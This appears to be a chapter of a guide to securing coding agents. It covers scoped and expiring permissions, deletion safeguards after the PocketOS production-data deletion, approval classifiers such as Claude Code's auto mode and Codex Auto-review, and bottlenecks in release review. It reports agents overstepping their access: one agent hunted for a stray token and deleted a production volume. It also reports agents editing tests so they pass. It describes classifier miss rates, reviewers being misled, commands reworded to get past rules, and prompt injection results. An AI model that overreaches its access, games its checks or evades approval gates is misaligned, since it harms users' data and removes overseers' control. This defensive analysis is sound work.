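Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this doesn't work for agents because they have no fixed code to analyse. An agent in effect writes a new program for each request. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, to say the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and it should have no other access to the user's account, but nobody could have written that rule before the user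 made the request.

If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read the issue but no longer needs to comment. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to choose permissions while the agent's context contains text from strangers, which may include requests for more access.

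Predicting which permissions an agent will need is even harder during a live fault. When logins fail, the cause could be in the sessions table, the email provider or a certificate, and the agent can't tell which to examine until it starts looking. Christodorescu and colleagues treat predicting permissions from a request as an open research problem. In the meantime, a team can start with narrow access, widen it when the agent finds a reason, and narrow it again afterwards.

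### Withdrawing access when a job ends

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built and tested Portico, a system that controls coding agents' permissions. For each task, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request later and what it can never have. The contract also states which event ends each temporary permission.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second, Portico checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handle. The agent may remember the file's name but can no longer open it. Portico runs the tests itself, so the agent can't keep or gain access by making claims about its progress.

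Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an openly available model. One set had 37 tasks, each run five times, and many of them required access beyond what the agent was initially given. The table shows how often the agent finished and how often it stayed within the contract.

| Access | Finished the task | Stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% |
| Narrow access that never widens | 21% | 100% |
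| Narrow access with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |

The 100% figures show that Portico enforced its contracts, but not that the contracts were right, because the same contract set the limits and defined what counted as a violation.

Santos-Grueiro also compared Portico with a version that granted the same access but never withdrew it. Both finished all ten tasks in this test. When the agent later tried to reuse its old access, Portico blocked every attempt and the other version allowed every one, which follows almost directly from the design. A third version showed the agent more options but applied the same expiry as Portico. It also blocked the old access in a related test, so hiding options wasn't needed to prevent reuse.

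Withdrawing access can keep agents from finishing their work. On 14 tasks from real Python projects, the main model succeeded every time under every kind of access. But in 42 supplementary runs, agents finished 31 with withdrawal and all 42 without it. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or offered no way to regain it, and to models that didn't ask again. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write, and it didn't test databases or hosting services. A team that copies the idea for production should make expired access easy to renew.

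### Removing permissions one at a time

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the permissions it has been given. It targets rules files that attackers have altered to request extra access. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rules file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first.

Aletheia uses a model to translate the rules file into separate permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. The agent does the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each time with a different one removed. Every run starts from the same files and keeps the rules file unchanged. If the function still passes its tests without a permission, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

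Removing a permission doesn't restrict an agent if another one allows the same access. For example, an agent that loses permission to read one file may still have permission to read the whole folder. Aletheia therefore checks that each removal reduces what the agent can do.

It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs very little access, so an unnecessary request is easier to spot than in a complicated task.

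A team could apply the same method to a proposed production credential by practising the job in staging. With eight permissions, that takes nine runs. There are two ways to misread the results:

- A failed run doesn't prove that the agent needed the missing permission, because it may have failed for another reason.
- Two permissions may each be unnecessary only because the other is there. If either of two editing tools can do the job, the agent can lose one but not both.

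The team should therefore run the task again with every apparently unnecessary permission removed. It should also test a difficult fault, because a credential with only the permissions needed for an easy one may not be enough.

### Limits on deletion in the target system

Deletion protection can limit the damage when a credential turns out to be too powerful. It is a setting that blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. It helps only if the agent's credential can't turn it off, since otherwise the agent can do that and then delete the resource.

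With delayed deletion, the system accepts the command but keeps the data for a while. The delay helps only if users can undo the deletion in that time. Railway delayed storage bucket deletions, but until August 2026 users couldn't cancel a pending one from its dashboard.

A third protection is to require whoever gives a command to confirm it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane complained that Railway's API had no confirmation step, such as typing DELETE. But an agent can type DELETE as easily as a person can, and the word is the same for every resource. Requiring the resource's name is a better check. Railway's dashboard does this, and a user in the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* describes typing in the volume's name.

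The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a long code, which didn't show that the volume was in production. If the API had also required the environment's name, an agent that believed the volume was in staging would have written "staging", and Railway could have rejected the command. Requiring the name catches mistakes about the target, but it doesn't stop an agent that looks up the correct name and repeats it.

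### What Railway, Prisma and Supabase changed

On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay on deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reported a volume deleted on 13 April, before the PocketOS deletion, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

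The delay covers deleting a volume but not wiping one. Wiping empties the volume and, according to Railway, deletes all its backups. A deleted volume is frozen during the 48 hours, so the app that uses it stays broken until one of the workspace's administrators restores it through a link that Railway emails them. If an agent deletes the volume on Friday evening, an administrator who first checks email on Monday will be too late to use the link.

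Railway has changed permissions less. Abdelwahab promised to make each token's scope clearer, but Railway's account, workspace and project tokens still don't limit which commands work. Its command-line program blocks AI agents from deleting files inside a volume. Railway doesn't document a similar block on the command that deletes a whole volume, and that command has an option to skip confirmation.

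According to Madden, Prisma 8 no longer has a command to reset a database, and it plans migrations without the shadow database that contributed to the Supabase loss. If an update to a development database would destroy data, Prisma stops and lists each table or column it would drop. An agent can still accept those changes with a short option, but the option covers no others.

Prisma 8 also records the version of each database's structure, and every migration names the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration doesn't run. Madden says this stops a migration sent to the wrong database. The check should work when the databases have different versions, but staging and production often have the same version just after a release, so it couldn't distinguish them then.

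Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that holds the production database's credentials, because the agent can connect to the database directly. Prisma plans to address this with a Migration Runner, which Madden described in July 2026 as coming soon for databases that Prisma hosts. The agent would request a migration, which the Runner would test on a copy of production or run on the live database. The agent would hold a token for the Runner but no database password. The token would still need narrow permissions, because a harmful migration does the same damage whichever program runs it.

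Supabase doesn't appear to have announced a change in response to the July loss. It already recommended the read-only, single-project setting for its connector in 2025. That setting wouldn't have stopped Prisma from emptying the tables, because Prisma connected to the database directly.

### The PocketOS task with these measures

The table goes through the PocketOS task again. Each row assumes that the earlier measures failed or were missing.

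| What the agent does | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meets a credential that doesn't match in staging | A working staging token and a way to report problems | The agent has less reason to search, but can still do so |
| Searches other files for a token | A proxy on another machine holds the token for web domains | The agent finds nothing it can use |
| Finds an old token | The token expired an hour after its last legitimate use | Railway rejects it |
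| Finds a token that still works | The token covers only staging | Railway refuses to delete the production volume |
| Finds a way to manage production domains | The proxy forwards only requests about domains | The proxy refuses the deletion |
| Sends Railway a deletion request with a powerful token | Deletion protection, if the host offers it, that the token can't switch off | The host refuses |
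| Gets the deletion accepted | A 48-hour delay | The bookings go offline, but an administrator can restore them |

The proxy best fits what Crane needed, because it would have allowed changes to production domains and nothing else. But it protects only the token it holds, so a team that has lost track of its tokens also needs protection on the volume itself.

Of these measures, the delay would have helped PocketOS's customers least. It would have saved the data, but drivers would still have arrived on Saturday to find no bookings unless someone had restored the volume overnight.

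### When access is too narrow to diagnose a fault

Access restrictions can hide the information an agent needs to diagnose a problem. Railway, for example, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other members can still release code to it by pushing to Git, but they can't view its logs, performance measurements or settings. An agent with that access could send a login fix to production but couldn't see whether it worked.

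Safer copies of the data can hide a fault as well. If a migration has locked the sessions table on the live database, nobody can log in, but the same table on a replica looks healthy. The agent needs permission to see which commands are running on the live database, and this is separate from permission to change anything there. Masking causes a similar problem if logins fail only for email addresses with a plus sign and the masked copy has replaced every address.

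An agent that can't see the cause of a failure has to guess, and each wrong guess can use up a release while customers stay locked out. The agent may also look for a way round the limit on its access, as the PocketOS agent did. A developer under pressure may also get round the limit by pasting raw logs into the conversation, passwords included, or by giving the agent an administrator's token and forgetting to take it back.

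The team can prepare for this by widening read access first and leaving write access unchanged. It can set up a second role that can read live logs and view running commands. This role would expire after an hour and be easy to renew. The team should also record each refused read, since several refusals during one fault show which permission the first role lacked. If the developer on call can grant the second role in a minute, they have little reason to hand over a personal login.

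## Deciding which actions need approval, and who gives it

Even with narrow access, an agent can do some things it shouldn't do unchecked, such as running a migration that drops a column. One policy is to have the agent ask a person before almost every action, which is roughly how Claude Code used to work. Its users approved nearly everything, and many turned the prompts off.

### Why asking about everything fails

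In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and an attentive user would have approved them too, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

Surveys give better evidence that people don't read the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves generously, so the real figures may be worse.

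Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so warnings may not help much. Habit also affects code review. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience.

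Reading a prompt carefully doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. A few of these 80 also involved such a prompt. Letting agents act without asking is common. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

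OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, and that one settings file permanently approved a command that starts Codex with its checks turned off. People who tire of constant prompts often remove the checks altogether, which can leave a team less protected than occasional prompts would.

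### Asking rarely, about things people can judge

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. A plan for the login fix might be to add a column to the accounts table, copy the old values into it and release the change to staging. The developer probably has an opinion about this plan, but not about each of the forty commands needed to carry it out.

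The 39% shows that people pay attention to plans, but not that they notice dangerous ones, since a developer may reject a plan because the design is clumsy. Still, the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. A plan can reveal all of these problems before the agent acts.

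People also do better with a few prompts in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including any amount or recipient.

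| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows routine actions and passes the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 on average | About 40% |

The standing rules did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a team should choose "allow" or "never" where it can and keep "ask" for actions where the right choice depends on the circumstances.

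Sandboxes help here too, since they removed 84% of prompts among Anthropic's staff. A model can then check most of the actions that remain.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan began in auto mode. Sessions launched from scripts still began in manual mode.

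Anthropic describes these steps:

1. **Safe tools.** The harness allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. It also follows the user's narrower permission rules.
2. **Project edits.** The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and connectors. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
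4. **Reasoned check.** If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers it again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.
5. **Denial and retry.** The harness gives the agent the reason for a block and tells it to look for a safer method, not a way round the block.
6. **Return to a person.** After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, as in a script, it ends the run.

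In the login job, the agent reads the code under the first step and edits it under the second. Its test command passes the fast filter. If it then tries to force-push to a shared branch, the filter should flag the command and the reasoned check should block it. The agent could push to a new branch instead, and the developer might not need to intervene.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so every task looks like a user's request. The classifier therefore checks each task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

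In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the classifier had a false-block rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of overeager actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. The lower miss rate is plausible because users rarely ask for secrets to be sent to a stranger, whereas overeager actions resemble what the user requested.

### Related consent and specific consent

In the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually overestimated what the user agreed to. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Its instructions tell it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

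The classifier's task is difficult because users describe goals, while it has to judge commands. Earlier approvals can also mislead it. Suppose a developer tells the agent to clear the sessions table in staging, and an hour later the agent runs the same command on a table that staging shares with production. The earlier request looks like permission, but the developer agreed only to a change that would affect staging.

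Making the classifier stricter would create other errors. Anthropic tried a version that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic says it tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Users can reduce the problem by naming both the action and the target, as in "Force-push to login-fix, which only you use", so that the agent has little to infer. An instruction as broad as "Do whatever you need" could make almost any later action look authorised.

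Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested how well models follow permissions. Each of their 50 scenarios keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence that someone has authorised it. A refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. A model that blocks every refund therefore gets half the cases wrong.

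Two of eight setups judged all 160 test cases correctly. The study didn't include auto mode or Codex's equivalent, but it has two lessons for a team that builds its own approval classifier:

- **A block may not be a judgement.** When Qwen3.5-9B had to give its answer in a detailed format, it failed to produce a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The system blocked all of those actions. A team that counted only blocks would have thought the model was cautious, when it had mostly failed to answer.
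- **A second reviewer can do more harm than good.** In a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but refused another 171 valid requests. The second model had made no mistakes in the refund-style scenarios, so a perfect score on one test didn't carry over to the other.

False blocks on that scale would give people a strong reason to bypass the checks. A team should test a new classifier on actions it must allow as well as on actions it must stop.

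### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier beats people comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and once in each session a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless. The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

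The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is low, so fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation. Cutting the number of prompts alone probably wouldn't have made these testers reliable.

There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison. Anthropic sells the product and published the result while making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They may also have struggled to tell what was normal in an unfamiliar project. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to judge than actions where the user's consent is in doubt.

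The study also measures people who click through prompts rather than review them carefully. Anthropic had said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The participants in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, over four times the testers' 13.6%. The two groups faced different tasks, and Yan's participants were probably more suspicious because seven of the 18 actions they saw were bad. But the gap suggests that people can catch more than the testers did.

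The results are evidence against having an inattentive person check the classifier's decisions. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those.

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and users chose their own mode. If users switch to manual approval for risky work, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval works well. At least one of Anthropic's customers switches to manual approval for risky work, as described below.

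### Codex Auto-review

With OpenAI's Auto-review, a second agent answers Codex's requests to cross the sandbox boundary, instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer method | 4 |
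| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests instead of three.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a larger sample of OpenAI's traffic. This shows how rarely the reviewer blocks work, but it doesn't measure safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To test safety, OpenAI used artificial cases, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager ones. Anthropic's classifier scored a similar 89%, but on different cases, so the figures don't show that the products are equally good. OpenAI sells the product it tested, though it admits that its own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

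OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer checks only requests to cross a boundary. If the sandbox already lets the agent reach a production database, the agent could empty it without review. Anthropic's classifier has a different gap, because it checks shell commands but not edits inside the project folder.

In one test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

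The test measures the models more than the two approval systems, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's classifier is better. With permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had more to stop, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

### What independent tests found

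Researchers outside the two companies have reported much weaker results for auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave it 128 requests for work such as cleaning up old files and managing servers, deliberately leaving the target, reach or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason is that the classifier never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. For example, when the usual cleanup command wasn't available, agents often edited the files that record the system's state. But even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

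Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a different kind of work. Most real requests are clearer than theirs. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the April 2026 test. For example, it now receives the repository's state before a command that could discard unsaved work. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on auto mode when a request is vague and the target is valuable.

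A command can do damage even when it is exactly what the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to run `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, and the script behind it dropped three tables. A person who read only the prompt would probably have approved it too.

In 102 tasks with this kind of hidden damage, harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with auto mode and 71.6% of runs without approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The classifier in these tests ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, and the runs without approval used a different harness, so the comparison roughly tests auto mode's design but doesn't test the product customers use.

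Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the container, runs the command with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. In the migration example, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

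Caper reduced harm to 7.8% in the tasks with hidden damage and blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the script was harmless. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper, harm in the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They tested their own system and ran each task once, but the difference is large.

Caper can't preview an email or a request to a hosting company, because it can't undo anything that leaves the container. But its approach could improve approval requests for database changes. The team can run the migration on a copy first and attach a list of the tables and rows it removed, so the approver can judge the effect instead of guessing what the command will do.

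### A worked example with 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions that need a check, and two of them are dangerous. Two is an assumed figure, because nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary work. A person who misses 86.4% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, would let through about 1.7 of them on average (2 × 0.864). The table shows the same calculation with other rates.

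| Approver and source of the rates | Dangerous actions allowed, of 2 | Harmless actions blocked, of 998 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, tester study | 1.7 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, 11% missed in the tester study and 0.4% false blocks in March | 0.2 | 4 |
| Auto mode, March tests only | 0.3 | 4 |
| Auto mode, checked actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 1.4 | 318 |

The second row combines rates from different datasets. The 11% comes from staged commands, and the 0.4% from the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff. The March figures also come from separate sets of harmless and dangerous actions. Only the last row uses a single set, and every request in it was ambiguous. A real team's results could fall almost anywhere between the second row and the last, depending on how clearly its developers write requests.

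The example also shows how a classifier could make better use of a person's time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, so 1,000 prompts would take more than two hours, and the person should refuse only one in 500. In the second row, the classifier blocks about six actions, roughly two of them dangerous. If those six went to a person, that person would have more reason to read each one, because about one in three should be refused.

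That person would never see the actions that the classifier wrongly allows. At a rate of 0.2 per 1,000, the classifier lets through one dangerous action for about every 5,000 it checks. Ten busy agents could take that many actions in a day or two. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one such action could do.

### Which actions still need a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers do, according to interviews it published. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure or sends commands to live services. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Garner Health's platform manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

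These are satisfied customers chosen by the vendor, but in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People seem more willing to read prompts about these actions than about routine commands.

A person should approve an action if one wrong decision could do lasting harm, or if the right decision depends on information that isn't in the conversation. The developer who set the task knows what they meant, but may not know who else uses a database the agent would change. When approval depends on that kind of knowledge, the request has to go to whoever is responsible for the affected system.

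| Action | Who approves | What the request should show |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside a tested sandbox | Nobody | Nothing |
| Routine commands outside the sandbox | Approval classifier | The command and the user's messages |
| Migration that deletes production data | The person responsible for the database | What disappeared in a trial run, and when someone last restored a backup |
| Force-push to a shared branch | A colleague who works on that branch | The work that would disappear |
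| Query for customers' personal data | The person responsible for the data | The fields, the number of customers and who receives the results |
| Email to customers | The person who will answer the replies | The final text and the number of recipients |
| Spending above the cap | The budget holder | The total so far, not only the new request |
| Wider access during a live fault | The developer on call | The extra permission and when it expires |

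Production releases that could cause harm that is hard to reverse need a person's approval as well as code review. The agent should not be able to take actions that the organisation could not survive, because even careful reviewers make mistakes.

Like other hard limits, these approvals work best when the system the agent is acting on enforces them. Claude Code applies the team's permission rules before its classifier, so a rule can also require a person's approval for a particular command, though the agent may be able to avoid the rule by rewording the command.

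If the approver doesn't answer, the agent should treat the silence as a refusal, and it can continue with other work in the meantime. A named deputy can decide when the approver is on holiday, so that requests don't have to wait.

Over time, the team may want to drop some approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that lets a type of action run automatically once people approve about 95% of requests for it without changes. Actions that are irreversible or have a large blast radius always need approval. That exception is sensible, but the 95% threshold comes from a single practitioner's article and nobody has tested it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, often without reading them, so a high approval rate may only show that people have stopped paying attention.

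A better test is to copy the tester study on a small scale. The team tells its approvers that it will occasionally send fake requests they should refuse, and makes sure that approving one does nothing. If someone approves a fake request to delete the customer database, the team should find out whether the prompt was unclear, whether that person gets too many prompts, or whether someone else should decide.

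## Releasing agents' work and undoing mistakes

Suppose some customers can't log in because the login code reads their address from the `contact_email` column of the accounts table instead of `email`. An old billing program sends invoices to the address in `contact_email`. The agent corrects the login code, but it also treats `contact_email` as a leftover copy and writes a migration that deletes it. The two columns match in the test data, but in production 4,000 customers have a different address for invoices, usually their accountant's.

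The team can easily revert the code, because version control keeps every earlier version. They can also add the `contact_email` column back, but it will be empty, because the addresses were never part of the code. So the team needs a release process that is likely to catch the deletion, and a separate way to restore the data if it doesn't.

### One change on its way to production

| Step | What happens | What it can catch | What it can miss here |
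|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | The agent edits the code and writes the migration | Nothing, but failed attempts don't affect anyone else | Everything |
| Automated tests | A server tests the change | Login code that still uses the deleted column | The billing program, if its code is in another repository |
| Review | A person reads the change | A deletion nobody asked for | One line in a long change |
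| Staging | The team runs the change on a copy of the system | A migration that fails or takes too long | Addresses that differ only in production |
| Release to a few customers | About 1% of customers get the new version | Faults that appear only in real use | Rare faults, and invoices that go out monthly |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | Rarer faults, if someone is watching | Anything that hasn't caused a visible problem yet |

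The tests are only useful if the agent can't weaken them. An agent told to make the tests pass may edit a test instead of the code, so a reviewer should see any changes to the tests separately.

A small release is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If customers log in 100,000 times a day and 1% of logins use the new version, it handles 1,000 logins on the first day. A fault that affects one login in 100 would cause about ten failures, enough for the release system to detect the problem and switch back to the old version. A fault that affects one login in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing that day.

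Migrations are an awkward fit for small releases. The old and new versions of the app usually share one database, so deleting a column deletes it for every customer, even if only 1% have the new code. Customers on the old version may then get errors because their code still expects the column. The team can avoid this by splitting the change in two:

1. Release the corrected login code and leave both columns in place. If something goes wrong, reverting the code is enough.
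2. Check which programs still read `contact_email`, and wait until the next invoices have gone out. If nothing needs the column, delete it in a separate change, after saving a copy.

The first change can go through with few formal steps. The second needs approval from the person responsible for the database, who now has only the deletion to review.

### One guarded crossing

An agent that tries ten versions of a login page might run 400 commands. If none of those commands can affect production, nobody has to review them, and the team needs to check only the version it wants to release.

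This works only if the agent has no other route into production:

- The release system holds the production credential, and the agent doesn't. GitHub's environments can work this way.
- The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request.
- A person reviews any change to the files that define the tests and release steps. These files are often in the same repository as the code, so an agent could otherwise remove a check in the same change that the check would have blocked.
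- An approval lapses if the agent adds anything to the change afterwards.

The drawback is that all the agents' finished work goes into one review queue. If agents produce 30 changes a day and the team can review 20 carefully, the queue grows by 50 in a working week. The team then has to let changes wait, review them less carefully, or skip human review for some of them.

### Review as the bottleneck

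*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did all three. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control group.

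By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. This comparison covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, and the increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. The study's main estimate of the gain linked to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

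The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 a year later, about 99 of which had none. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the period, up from about 19%.

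The remaining human review also became less thorough. Reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

This didn't lead to a visible collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on incidents, and reverts are a poor measure of the worst incidents. A team that lost 4,000 addresses would restore them from a backup, which wouldn't count as a revert.

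A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that much of the extra code doesn't lead to extra releases. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. With all the tools studied, including agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and opened about 150% more pull requests, but published only 30% more releases.

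The researchers attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. But a release can contain one change or a hundred, so the figures don't show that the other changes were held up. The study also relies mainly on public projects and leaves out companies' internal software.

Neither study shows how much guardrails reduce output or how much damage they prevent, because neither compared teams with strict and loose release rules or measured damage from agents' commands. Some of the gap between 180% and 30% may be code that wasn't worth releasing, so the gap shouldn't be read as output lost to guardrails. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had generally increased but total use had not.

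Figures from companies that sell testing and release tools show a similar pattern. CircleCI (2026) analysed about 28 million automated build and test runs from September 2025. According to Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, and fell 7% on the main branch, the shared version that teams release from. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported that the success rate had recovered by August 2026, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. Confident Commit is CircleCI's newsletter, and CircleCI benefits if teams decide they need more testing.

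The team can protect its reviewers' attention without restricting what agents try. It can limit how many pull requests each agent may have open at once, so that an agent compares its ten login pages on its own branch and submits only the best one. It can also ask for small changes, since the median pull request at the company in the first study grew from 35 to 61 lines. As He and colleagues advise, the team can decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Wording changes on a help page are good candidates for skipping human review, unlike migrations, login code and changes to the release process.

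### AI use and unstable releases

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how quickly and reliably they release software. It measures instability by how often a release needs urgent repair and how many releases are unplanned fixes. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, found that people who used and relied on AI more reported faster delivery but more instability. In the previous year's survey, AI use was associated with slower delivery, so its association with speed had improved but its association with stability had not.

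DORA's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes and exposes weaknesses in the steps after coding. Google Cloud (2025) says strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback keep the additional changes from causing more instability. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the same research and adds that testing and change approval have to grow with the volume of code.

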